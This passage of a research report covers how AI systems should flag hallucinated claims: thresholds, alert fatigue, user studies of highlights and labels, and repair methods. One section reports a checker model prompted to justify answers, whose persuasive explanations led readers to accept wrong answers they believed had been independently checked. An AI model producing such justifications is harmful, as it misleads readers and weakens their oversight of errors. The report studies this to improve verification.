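*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

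A warning takes up the reader's time and can cast doubt on a sound claim. *The Performance–Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that incorrect highlights make it harder for readers to take in information.

The rule comes from medicine, where a doctor may have to decide on treatment before the diagnosis is certain. Pauker and Kassirer presented an early version in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give the same formula, 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), with *C* replaced by *H*, the harm of treating a patient who doesn't have the disease. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* uses the formula in reverse, to work out from someone's threshold how they weigh the two possible errors. If a man would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer was 20% or more,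 but not if it was lower, he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

As an example with invented values, suppose a false warning about either a drug dose or a minor date does 1 unit of harm. For a dose in an answer for nurses, a correct warning might have a benefit of 99 units, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. For the year a museum opened, a correct warning might have a benefit of half a unit, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 67%.

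Suppose the judge from the first table flags both claims, at a base rate of 2%. Each then has a 6% chance of being a mismatch. The system should warn about the dose but not the date. It should word the warning as a request to check the dose, since 94% of such warnings would be wrong. It could still report the date if it had stronger evidence, such as code finding a different opening year in a passage about the same museum.

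The rule covers one warning at a time, but a false alarm can also make readers less likely to heed the next warning. *C* should include this effect. If it made a false alarm ten times as harmful, the threshold for the dose would rise from 1% to 9%, and the warning would no longer be worth showing.

### Separate thresholds for contradicted and absent claims

By the same rule, a system should not treat all mismatches alike. A warning about a contradicted claim can quote the conflicting passage, but a claim the sources don't mention may well be true. In an experiment by Fadeeva and colleagues, at least 85% of one small model's unsupported claims were true.

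Suppose a false warning does 1 unit of harm, a warning about a false claim has a benefit of 4 units, and a warning about a true claim that the source omits has no benefit. The threshold for reporting contradicted claims is then 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. If only 15% of absent claims are false, a correct "absent" warning has an average benefit of 0.15 × 4 = 0.6, and the threshold is 1 / (1 + 0.6), or 63%. The two thresholds should be much closer for contracts or clinical guidelines, where an addition matters even if it is true.

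Das and colleagues also regard contradicted claims as more severe. When they paired GPT-5 with embedding-based search, 5.6% of its claims about data protection law were unsupported or contradicted, but only 1.5% were contradicted. If a system warned about both kinds equally, most of its correct warnings would therefore be about unsupported claims. This split is only a rough guide, because several of the contradiction rates for the civil code are higher than the totals that should include them. The two measures may not compare the claims with the same text.

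### Setting the thresholds on local data

These thresholds work only if *p* is a real probability, and a detector's score usually isn't one. If 2% of claims were mismatches, a claim that Mulakkayala and colleagues' judge scored below 0.10 would have only about an 8% chance of being a mismatch.

A threshold that suits one task can also fail on another. With the threshold at 0.50, Mulakkayala and colleagues' judge flagged 34% of the claims in summaries but 50% of those in answers to questions. The median score was 0.97 for summaries but 0.56 for answers, which is so close to the threshold that a small change in it would affect many more claims in the answers. Fox and colleagues report a similar problem with two detectors for facts missing from medical notes. The thresholds that worked on a benchmark did not work on notes from commercial products, and an operator would have to reset them using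 error-free notes from its own system.

Base rates also vary. *K-FinHallu* (2026) estimates that 22% of answers from a live financial service contained hallucinations, whereas the best system in the legal study made unsupported or contradicted claims in 8% of its civil-code answers.

An operator can set a threshold by running the detector on claims that people have already found to be sound, then choosing a score that only, say, 1% of them fall below. The sample needs to be fairly large, because even with 1,000 sound claims, 10 of which trigger a warning, the true false-alarm rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. Fifty answers with 20 claims each would provide 1,000 claims, but more answers would be better because claims in the same answer tend to share the same problems.

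The operator should then group claims by score and count the mismatches in each group. If people find 30 mismatches among 100 claims in the lowest-scoring group, *p* for that group is about 30%. The answers must be a random sample of what the system produces, because a sample of suspicious answers would make *p* too high. A new model, prompt or document collection can change these numbers, so the operator needs to repeat the process after each change.

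### Alert fatigue in hospitals and software companies

Hospitals have decades of experience with frequent warnings. Prescribing software alerts doctors when they order a drug that may interact with another, and doctors dismiss most of these alerts. At a Saudi hospital in 2020, doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023). *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, reports override rates from 49% to 96% across health systems. It also cites research in which doctors paid less attention to each alert as the number per visit rose.

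False alarms can lead people to dismiss alerts out of habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians who override alerts automatically also miss the ones that could prevent harm.

But doctors who override an alert do not always ignore it. In the Saudi hospital, the two most common reasons doctors gave for overriding were that they would follow the recommendation to monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%). These doctors went ahead with the prescription but apparently took the advice.

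Clinicians accept alerts more readily when the alerts are more selective. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). They accepted 40% when the patient had already had such a drug, and the counts imply that they accepted 96% when the patient had not. Doctors seem to have heeded the alerts that gave them new information. The review describes a hospital where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. After a redesign cut the number of alerts by 75%, staff accepted them more readily.

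Software developers behave similarly. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) cites a study of 30 open-source Java projects in which developers never addressed 56% of the security warnings. It also cites a survey of developers at Microsoft, who said they would accept some missed bugs in exchange for far fewer false alarms. More than two thirds of the papers reviewed in *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026) named false alarms as a recurring problem.

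These percentages are poor predictors of how readers will respond to warnings in AI answers. A drug alert interrupts the doctor and requires a response, while a reader can skip a mark in a text. Doctors and developers see the same kinds of warning every day, but an occasional user of a search engine may never see enough warnings to learn how often they are wrong. Most of the studies also recorded what people did without randomly varying the share of false alarms, so they can't separate the effect of false alarms from that of time pressure or poor design. The comparison is closest for people who use one AI assistant all day, such as customer-service staff or paralegals.

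Warnings also differ in how long they take to check. Developers at Tencent spent 10 to 20 minutes on each warning, and about one in four was real, so finding each bug took 40 to 80 minutes. If a reader needs 30 seconds to compare a claim with a quoted passage, finding a real mismatch takes about eight minutes even when only 6% of warnings are right. Someone reviewing a contract might accept that, but few people would spend that long on a search answer. Readers will therefore probably tolerate lower precision when each warning comes with the relevant passage.

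### Ranking, merging and capping warnings

Once the system knows *p*, *B* and *C* for each flagged claim, it can rank the warnings by their expected value, *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. The table shows three flagged claims in an invented answer about a medicine:

| Claim | *p* | *B* | *C* | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum daily dose | 6% | 99 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Year of approval | 90% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 |
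| Name of the manufacturer | 30% | 2 | 1 | −0.1 |

The warning about the dose comes first, even though the dose is probably correct, because an error there would matter more than one in the year of approval, which is almost certainly wrong. The manufacturer's name gets no warning because the harm from a false alarm would outweigh the warning's likely benefit.

An operator can set *B* by type of claim, with high values for doses, prices and legal deadlines. In the medical notes that Fox and colleagues audited, errors were concentrated in a few areas, including allergies, medication and the patient's identity. In another 46 findings, the note recorded a plan as already carried out, such as a heart test that nobody had yet booked. They graded 44 of these as critical. Many errors matter little, however. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in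 which clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes, and considered only 44% of them serious enough to affect a patient's care.

A language model can also grade severity, but it may underrate some errors. Fox and colleagues had models grade their findings using written criteria. The doctor on the team upheld 20 findings, giving 16 the same grade as the models had and the other four a higher one. It would be safer to give dose errors a minimum severity that the model can't lower.

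Merging duplicate warnings makes a report less repetitive. If an answer gives 14 May as the bridge's reopening date in its first paragraph and again in its conclusion, one warning should cover both. The system can merge warnings that concern the same detail and are based on the same source passage, or ask a model whether one correction would fix them all. When Fox and colleagues used a model to group their 618 findings in this way, about 265 distinct errors remained. A simpler method, grouping findings with similar descriptions, left between 352 and 529. Much of the repetition came from searching each note 12 times, so a detector that checks each claim once would produce fewer duplicates.

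A cap limits how many warnings appear at once. The hospital studies don't establish a particular number, but a short answer might show the three highest-ranked warnings and put the rest in a list the reader can open. The cap should not apply to serious contradictions, because readers could miss an error such as a wrong dose. If an answer has many well-founded warnings, a single notice that much of it lacks support would be more useful than three separate warnings.

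### When readers take unmarked text as verified

Showing fewer warnings leaves more text unmarked, and readers may assume that it has passed a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In the first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines, and some of them saw a "disputed" tag on half the false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. But the average rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a tag, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. Both effects were small, and the rise for untagged headlines was about a third the size of the drop for tagged ones. When asked, 21.5% of participants said they thought somebody had checked and verified the untagged headlines.

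The second experiment, with 1,568 people, used a conspicuous red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines and asked which ones participants would consider sharing:

| Headlines | No stamps shown to anyone in the group | "FALSE" stamps on some headlines |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a stamp | – | 16.1% |
| False, without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% |

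It was partly reasonable to trust the headlines without a stamp more, because 16 of those 20 were true, compared with half of all the headlines. Claims that a good detector doesn't flag are also more likely to match their sources. If the judge from the first table doesn't flag a claim, the chance of a mismatch falls from 2% to 0.4%.

The risk is greater when mismatches are common and the detector misses many of them. With a base rate of 33%, a recall of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, about one in five unmarked claims would still be a mismatch. Users would still think the detector was excellent, because 92% of its warnings would be right.

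Readers can also misunderstand what a label means. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) showed 1,354 people news posts with images, some labeled as AI-generated. The labels had nothing to do with whether the posts were true, but people who saw them were more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, most of which had no label, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI-generated ones. Readers could similarly take "not found in the retrieved documents" to mean "false", and the absence of that label to mean "true".

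People may also search less carefully when a tool is helping them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes "errors of omission", in which people miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), participants looked for visual defects in video games. On defects that the AI missed, people working with the AI were right 24.6% of the time, compared with 34.8% for people working alone. People who had both the AI's help and background information about defects scored 35.7%, so the loss is avoidable.

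When Pennycook and colleagues also stamped three quarters of the true headlines "TRUE", the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, because participants could see that nobody had checked the unstamped ones. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a study of a tool that highlights faulty arguments, suggests hiding the highlights at first so that people read the text for themselves. The tool's developers had not tested this, and people who have already formed an opinion may resist a later correction.

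An answer could likewise distinguish claims that match the source, claims with a warning and claims the system did not check. "Matches the source" is safer wording than "verified", since the source may be wrong. Flagged claims that fell below the threshold or the cap should not count as matching. On the Harlow Bridge answer, a line could read "5 claims checked: 3 match the source, 1 conflicts with it and 1 was not found", so that readers know the check covered the cost and the contractor as well as the marked date and name.

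## What readers do when claims are marked as doubtful

Marking "14 May 2024" as doubtful in the Harlow Bridge answer works if the reader then finds the right date. Researchers have tested many kinds of marks, but they have mostly measured things that are easier to measure, such as whether people trust the answer or which design they like.

Researchers measure trust, an attitude, by having people rate statements such as "I could trust the AI tool". Preference is the design people pick from several. To measure the ability to catch errors, researchers have to mix wrong answers with right ones and count how many of each people accept. They call accepting a wrong answer *overreliance*. They need both counts because someone who rejects every answer has no overreliance. The three outcomes can change in different directions. A mark that lowers trust in a bad answer may be working well, and readers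 may like a design that doesn't help them find any errors.

A review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separates three steps: suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and relying on it. All 18 studies in its main table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined suspicion. So when marking a claim as doubtful doesn't change what people accept, it is often unclear whether they ignored the mark, noticed it but didn't check, or checked and reached the wrong conclusion. The review also describes an experiment in which shoppers choosing a car were more satisfied with AI search than with ordinary search, even when their choices were less accurate.

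### Which marks readers prefer

The best evidence on preference comes from Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025). *Highlight All the Phrases* reports two experiments with 104 IBM employees each. In the first, participants read an answer about Beyoncé's film roles and co-stars, along with a source text condensed from Wikipedia. The researchers wrote the answer themselves and made about half of it wrong. In the second, the researchers edited errors into a correct AI answer to a medical or personnel question.

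Everyone rated the plain answer first and then six marked versions. One style coloured the whole answer on a scale from red to green, according to how well each part agreed with the source. Another coloured only the parts that scored below 0.5 out of 1, and the last printed the scores as numbers. Each style came in two versions, one that scored whole phrases and one that scored single terms. Trust and ease of checking are ratings from 1 to 7, with the first experiment before the slash. In the last column, 1 is the best possible rank:

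| Version | Trust | Ease of checking | Average rank (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 2.63 / 2.75 | 4.29 / 4.81 | 5.14 |
| Every phrase coloured | 3.31 / 3.67 | 4.74 / 5.03 | 2.56 |
| Only doubtful phrases coloured | 3.22 / 3.38 | 4.53 / 4.58 | 3.62 |
| Phrases with numbers | 3.21 / 3.55 | 4.38 / 4.51 | 3.56 |
| Every term coloured | 3.62 / 3.34 | 4.72 / 4.23 | 3.94 |
| Only doubtful terms coloured | 3.49 / 3.18 | 4.88 / 4.44 | 4.02 |
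| Terms with numbers | 3.54 / 2.94 | 4.32 / 3.57 | 5.16 |

Readers clearly preferred answers with every phrase coloured. The colouring may also have made answers easier to check, but its advantage over the plain answer was statistically significant in the first experiment and not in the second. Marking single terms worked less well in the second experiment, where the answers had 17 or 39 marked terms instead of 10. Answers with numbers on every term seemed harder to check than answers with no marks.

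Trust rose even though the marks exposed many errors, possibly because people were rating their trust in the AI system "with the information presented in this way" and so gave credit to the checking as well as the answer. Do and colleagues also found that people who had first judged the answer inaccurate trusted it more after seeing the marks, while people who had judged it accurate trusted it less. They suggest that marks help people adjust their trust in the right direction. That may be so, but only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had judged the answer accurate, and unusually high or low first ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate again, even without marks.

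The researchers set the scores by hand in the first experiment. In the second, a program produced them by comparing the edited answer with the correct original, which a real system wouldn't have. No detector produced the scores in either experiment, and nobody had to find an error.

### Highlights and references in search answers

Highlighting lowered trust in a much larger experiment by Li and Aral (2025), *Human Trust in AI Search*. In March and April 2024, 4,927 US adults read answers that Google's AI had given to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. The wording was the same for everyone, but different groups saw the answers with highlights, references or other additions. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. Trust was the average of these five ratings, with bias reversed.

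Compared with the same answers without additions, highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on a seven-point scale, and references raised it by 0.091. Highlighting also lowered people's willingness to share an answer with a friend by 0.179, while references raised it by 0.121. These average effects are small but statistically reliable because there were so many participants. The effects on trust varied by topic, with highlighting lowering it significantly on five of the nine questions and references raising it significantly on three.

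The highlights were closer to mismatch warnings than to confidence scores, although the paper describes them as confidence scores. The researchers put orange on claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online, and green on claims with a valid reference. They told participants that orange meant Google had either found content that probably differed from the claim or found nothing relevant.

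The paper's experiment doesn't quite establish the abstract's claim that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low. Trust fell when answers had only orange highlights, and fell less when they had both colours. No answers had only green highlights, so the orange could account for the whole drop.

Some loss of trust was also appropriate, because orange marked claims that had real evidence against them. Participants rated whole answers, so the results can't show whether they doubted the right sentences. They also spent less time on highlighted answers than on plain ones. The highlighted answers had no references, so a reader who saw orange could do little except believe the answer less.

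References raised trust by about the same amount whether or not they were all valid. The test was mild, though. In seven of the nine answers, Li and Aral replaced only one reference with a broken, irrelevant or invented one. The other two answers already contained invented references, so both versions had them. A reader who opened one of the valid links would have had no reason for suspicion. Even so, the result fits what reviewers in the EBU study described as "ceremonial citations", which reassure readers who don't open them.

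### Confidence labels and source icons

A "low confidence" label may make readers believe a correct answer less. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), from the University of Copenhagen and Meta, tested this in *When Should I Trust This?* by assigning labels without regard to whether the answers were right. They showed each of 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Half of the possible answers were wrong, including one that advised watering a snake plant every day.

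Some participants saw a "high confidence" or "low confidence" label under the answer, or the same words in a more prominent bubble. Others saw a percentage (85% or 30%), icons of sources, or icons with a sentence such as one warning that few sources gave the same instructions. A control group saw only the answer. Participants then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5:

| Comparison | Average accuracy rating |
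|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3.78 |
| Wrong answers | 3.63 |
| High confidence shown | 3.77 |
| Low confidence shown | 3.62 |

The confidence level shown therefore influenced people's judgement about as much as whether the answer was right. Its effect also didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. People apparently shifted their judgement partway towards what the label suggested, which helps only if the label is usually correct.

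Plain labels and source icons led to slightly more trust than percentages, but no design differed significantly from showing nothing. After participants learned whether the answer was correct, the differences between designs disappeared, and trust depended almost entirely on correctness. Participants who had seen high confidence lost an average of 0.57 points of trust, compared with 0.41 for those who had seen low confidence.

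The eight AI users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what a confidence score means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already double-checked the answer, so the user didn't need to. Some participants switched between meanings during their interview. A label such as "the source gives 14 March" would avoid this problem because it has only one plausible meaning.

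The experiment measured first impressions of a static picture. Participants couldn't open a source, and nothing depended on whether they were right. In a separate survey of 1,000 AI users, only 39 said they never verified answers. Respondents mostly reported searching online or reading the AI's sources, and few methods were less common than asking the AI how confident it was. These habits are self-reported, and other experiments have found that many people don't open the sources they are given.

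### Highlighting errors or hiding them

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested what people accepted as well as what they trusted. They gave 148 people from their own company four short biographies each, with a link to each subject's Wikipedia page. The biographies came from the FActScore collection, so human annotators had already checked every fact. On average, a biography contained 34 facts, about 15 of them wrong.

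Each participant saw one of five versions. The biography had no marks, orange on the wrong parts, blue on the correct parts, "[..]" in place of the wrong parts, or vaguer wording for them. In the vaguer version, for example, "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct. The researchers had picked it at random from the original facts, so it could be right or wrong. Trust and perceived correctness are on a scale from 1 to 5:

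| Version | Trust | Perceived correctness | Statements judged correctly | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 3.22 | 3.15 | 78% | 58% |
| Wrong parts in orange | 3.23 | 2.78 | 66% | 37% |
| Correct parts in blue | 3.31 | 3.17 | 78% | 60% |
| Wrong parts removed | 3.87 | 3.77 | 86% | 59% |
| Wrong parts made vague | 3.87 | 3.78 | 90% | 56% |

Removing or blurring the wrong parts earned more trust than the other three versions. It also led to more correct judgements than orange highlighting. Accuracy was 66% with highlighting and 78% with no marks, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that highlights made people worse at spotting errors.

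The 66% is still surprising because the highlights were based on careful human labels, so anyone who rejected the orange text and accepted the rest should have been right nearly every time. Perhaps some participants relied on the highlights instead of opening Wikipedia, without fully understanding what the highlights meant. Participants who saw highlights did open Wikipedia less often, but this difference wasn't significant either. Do and Geyer mention an earlier study in which programmers were confused about why an AI would highlight its own mistakes instead of hiding them.

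The comparison favours hiding in several ways. The labels were perfect, so removing the wrong parts left a text without errors, which readers had good reason to trust more. False statements in the test were also missing from that text, which gave readers a reason to reject them. A real detector would remove correct facts whenever it raised a false alarm, but participants could hardly have noticed such losses because almost none had heard of the people in the biographies. The researchers also corrected the vague wording by hand.

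### Whether highlights reduce overreliance

Highlighting doubtful claims can make people more careful about the whole answer, including the parts that are right. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson tested AI advice on law-school admission questions and on estimating numbers. According to Warren and colleagues' summary, highlighting uncertain parts of the advice reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers.

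Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose highlights lead people to reject 60% of wrong answers instead of 40%, and 15% of correct answers instead of 10%. If 30 of 100 answers are wrong, people catch six more errors and reject three or four more correct answers. If only five are wrong, they catch one more error and reject nearly five more correct answers. Most experiments include many wrong answers, which makes highlights look more useful than they would be with an accurate system.

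Other studies suggest that the content of a warning matters. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" had no effect on whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, people who learned where a particular AI tended to fail got better at detecting its errors in all three tasks. A general notice applies equally to every sentence, so readers can't use it to decide which ones to check.

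Wording that expresses doubt can also help. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), by Kim, Liao and colleagues, tested answers from a medical search engine. According to Do and Geyer, first-person doubt like that in the title reduced overreliance and helped people judge which answers were correct. Warren and colleagues add that the effect was very sensitive to phrasing. In programming, highlighting the code that people were likely to edit helped them finish faster. Such highlights are more useful than a measure of the model's own uncertainty.

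Long answers also make readers choose which of many marks to check. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that ranks the doubtful parts of an answer, explains why each is doubtful and suggests what to do about it. In a test with 18 people who could do only a limited amount of checking, participants checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the work less demanding with the tool than with plain confidence cues. The result is promising, but the group was small and the researchers were testing their own design.

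Before building the tool, Mei and colleagues asked 12 people to read AI-written texts and highlight whatever seemed uncertain. Both very specific and vague details made readers suspicious. Readers who knew little about the subject often doubted the text as a whole but could not point to a particular claim. These readers most need errors marked for them, and they are also the least able to tell when a mark is wrong.

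### The whole document, three passages or an explanation

What a system shows next to a claim may matter more than how it marks it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared three kinds of evidence. They recruited 162 people in the United States and divided them into groups of 54. Each person checked 15 details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, five per article:

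- the location of the study
- the digital technology used
- the threats to the animal
- the main finding
- the recommended actions

About 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had a model produce "plausible but incorrect answers" and then edited them to match the style of the correct ones. For an article about a study in Scotland that used camera traps, for example, the wrong answers gave the location as Alberta and the technology as drones with thermal cameras.

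The first group could open and search the whole article as a PDF. The second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, which a program selected by word overlap. The third read an explanation from a language model. Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect and rated their confidence in that decision:

| Measure | Whole document | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
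| Time per correct decision | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Decisions that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence in the decision (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The last two rows follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The share of wrong answers caught is then (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6.

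Accuracy was similar with all three kinds of evidence, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the groups made different mistakes. If 30 out of 100 answers were wrong, people shown an explanation would accept about 18 wrong answers and reject one correct answer. People shown passages would accept about six wrong answers and reject 11 correct ones. Irons and colleagues confirm that the explanation group was significantly worse than the other two at detecting wrong answers. That group was just as confident in its decisions as the others, and it trusted the AI that had produced the answers more.

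If only 5% of answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, those given an explanation would be right 95% of the time and those given passages 84%. But the explanation group would still miss most of the errors, so overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a warning system.

Passages led people to reject about one correct answer in six. Irons and colleagues speculate that when three paragraphs weren't enough to confirm an answer, people tended to reject it. Accuracy was similar in all three groups for short facts, such as a location, but for lists and summaries, people with the whole document did significantly better than those with an explanation. They also seemed to do better than those with passages, though that gap could be due to chance.

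The participants were members of the public checking popular articles, and each had only one kind of evidence. The researchers excluded people who mostly didn't open the evidence. In ordinary use, many readers wouldn't look at it, and careful readers could read a passage first and then open the full document.

### What the explanation result does and does not show

The explanations did poorly in large part because of the prompt, which gave the model the article and the answer, asked for its reasoning, and told it to "justify why this answer is appropriate". Participants, however, were told that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it seemed correct, so they expected an independent check. The explanation they got usually argued in favour of the answer.

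The result shows that a second AI can persuade people to accept a wrong answer if they believe it has checked the answer. This matters because all real detectors miss some errors. If a detector labels a wrong claim as supported and adds a fluent justification, a reader may be less likely to notice the error than if the detector had displayed nothing.

The study doesn't show how people respond to a checker that disagrees with the answer. The model sometimes ignored its instructions and explained why a wrong answer was wrong. The researchers kept those explanations, so the averages combine them with the ones that followed instructions. People may have caught wrong answers mainly when the explanation objected to them and accepted most of the other wrong answers. If so, readers largely adopt the checker's verdict, and they would catch about as many errors as it does and reject correct answers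 when it raises a false alarm.

Irons and colleagues offer another reason why passages did better. In research on automation, tools that gather information usually help people, while tools that recommend a decision make them less attentive and less likely to notice mistakes. The passages gave readers information and left the decision to them. A warning shown with a quoted passage would combine both kinds of tool, recommending a decision and giving readers the text to check it against.

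One alternative is to have the model argue both for and against the answer. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which this reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. Blanchard and colleagues describe another study in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong AI answers, while source links and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. This is compatible with the finding that references raise trust, because links can make most readers more trusting and still help the few who open them catch an error.

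### Why the results seem to conflict

The experiments disagree partly because they measured different outcomes, and partly because the marks and other aids differed in how often they were wrong:

| Study | Basis of the marks or evidence | Could they mislead? | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do and colleagues | Scores set by hand or computed from the correct answer | Rarely | Trust, ease, preference |
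| Li and Aral | Highlights placed by hand | Rarely | Trust, willingness to share |
| Warren and colleagues | Confidence assigned regardless of the truth | About half the time | Perceived accuracy, trust |
| Do and Geyer | Human fact-checks | Rarely | Trust, statements judged correctly |
| Irons and colleagues | Passages found by a program, or a model's justification | Often, in the case of the justification | Time, acceptance, errors caught |

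The sharpest conflict is that coloured text raised trust among the IBM employees but lowered it in the Google experiment. The employees had the source text and could see that the marks were right. They had also just read the same answer without marks, and about half of the first one was visibly wrong, so the marks confirmed errors that most had already noticed. The Google participants saw a plausible answer with orange patches and no source, so the marks made them doubt claims they could not check.

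Hiding errors also raised trust for a different reason than colouring them did. Removing the wrong parts of a biography made the text more accurate, whereas colouring an answer only gave people information about it. Only the first result comes with evidence that people judged more statements correctly.

The labels in these experiments were either nearly perfect or unrelated to the truth. None came from a detector like those available now, which are right most of the time but still make mistakes. Readers can safely follow every mark when the labels are perfect, but with a real detector they have to decide which marks to believe. After repeated false alarms, they may gradually start ignoring the other marks too, as happens with alerts in hospitals. A single session with a few answers is too short to show this.

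Readers who saw a mark, such as a colour or a score of 30%, also had to find the relevant passage themselves. None of these experiments showed the conflicting source sentence beside the mark, for example "The Harlow Bridge reopened on 14 March 2024" beside a marked "14 May 2024". The Australian study came closest because it showed passages, but it did so for right and wrong answers alike, with no warning. People would probably catch more errors if the conflicting sentence were already in front of them.

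There is even less evidence about how readers treat claims that are absent from the source, such as the one about Maria Holt. The Google experiment used orange highlights both for claims that conflicted with the source and for claims that were absent from it, so its results can't show whether people treat the two differently.

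## Correcting, removing or flagging a claim

A system that finds a mismatch can rewrite the claim, replace it with text from the source, delete it, withhold the whole answer, or leave the claim in place with a warning. The two mismatches in the Harlow Bridge answer show how much the choice depends on the label:

| Action | "14 May 2024" (contradicted) | "Maria Holt" (absent) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | The date becomes 14 March 2024 | There is no right name to put in, so the phrase has to go |
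| Replace with source text | "The Harlow Bridge reopened on 14 March 2024 after repairs costing £4.2 million" | No sentence in the source covers the point |
| Delete | The answer has no reopening date | The answer names no engineer |
| Withhold the answer | The reader also loses the correct cost and contractor | The same |
| Warn | The date stays, with a note | The name stays, with a note |

The passage that contradicts a claim usually contains the detail needed to correct it. A claim that is absent from the sources has no such passage, so repairing it nearly always means removing it.

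### Deleting, replacing and rewriting

Mulakkayala and colleagues tried three kinds of repair on the same answers. Their detector had flagged 916 of RAGTruth's 2,700 test answers, which a rule-based splitter cut into 7,926 claims. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters then compared each claim with the source and gave 3,014 of them a support score below 0.50. Those claims went through each of these methods:

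- **Deletion** removed all of them.
- **Source replacement** swapped in the source fragment that shared the most words with the claim. If the fragment failed a check, the program deleted the claim.
- **Rewriting** had a smaller Qwen model reword the claim. If the new wording failed the check, the program tried a source fragment, and if that failed too, it deleted the claim.

The check combined a search for new numbers, dates and names with a second reading by the larger model.

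| Method | Claims rewritten | Claims replaced with source text | Claims deleted | Text kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | – | – | 3,014 | 64.3% |
| Source replacement | – | 766 | 2,248 | About 75% |
| Rewriting | 913 | 459 | 1,642 | 80.1% |

Even the rewriting method deleted more than half of the flagged claims, because the small model often produced no new wording and nearly half of the rewordings it did produce failed the check.

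In the example with the invented arrest date of March 26, deletion removed the correct prison term along with the date. Rewriting kept the prison term, producing "She could face 15 years in prison", and source replacement produced almost the same sentence. Deletion would have done equally well if the splitter had separated the date from the prison term, so part of the advantage of rewriting here comes from coarse splitting.

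Deletion does more damage to instructions. One answer told the reader to scroll down to the "Default browser section" of a page, but the source calls it the "Web browser section". Rewriting corrected the name. Source replacement also corrected it, but produced a clumsy sentence that began with "Step 4". Deletion removed the step, which could leave a reader unable to finish.

Source replacement failed badly on a restaurant review, where the program replaced the claim that the ambiance was "classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements" with "Additionally, the menu is too scattered and overwhelming." The new sentence is faithful to the source, but it has nothing to do with ambiance and turns a compliment into a complaint. The check on numbers and names could not prevent this, because the replacement came straight from the source. The sentence still counts as a success under the measure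 of text kept.

The same check would make two kinds of mistake on the Harlow Bridge answer. If the model wrongly flagged the council's £2.8 million, the check would reject any rewrite that kept the figure, because the source does not contain it. A rewrite in which the council paid £4.2 million would pass the search for new numbers, and only the model's second reading could stop it.

### What three judges made of the repairs

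Three language models then read every answer before and after repair and marked unsupported text. The table gives the share of answers in which each judge marked at least one stretch:

| Judge | Original | After deletion | After source replacement | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

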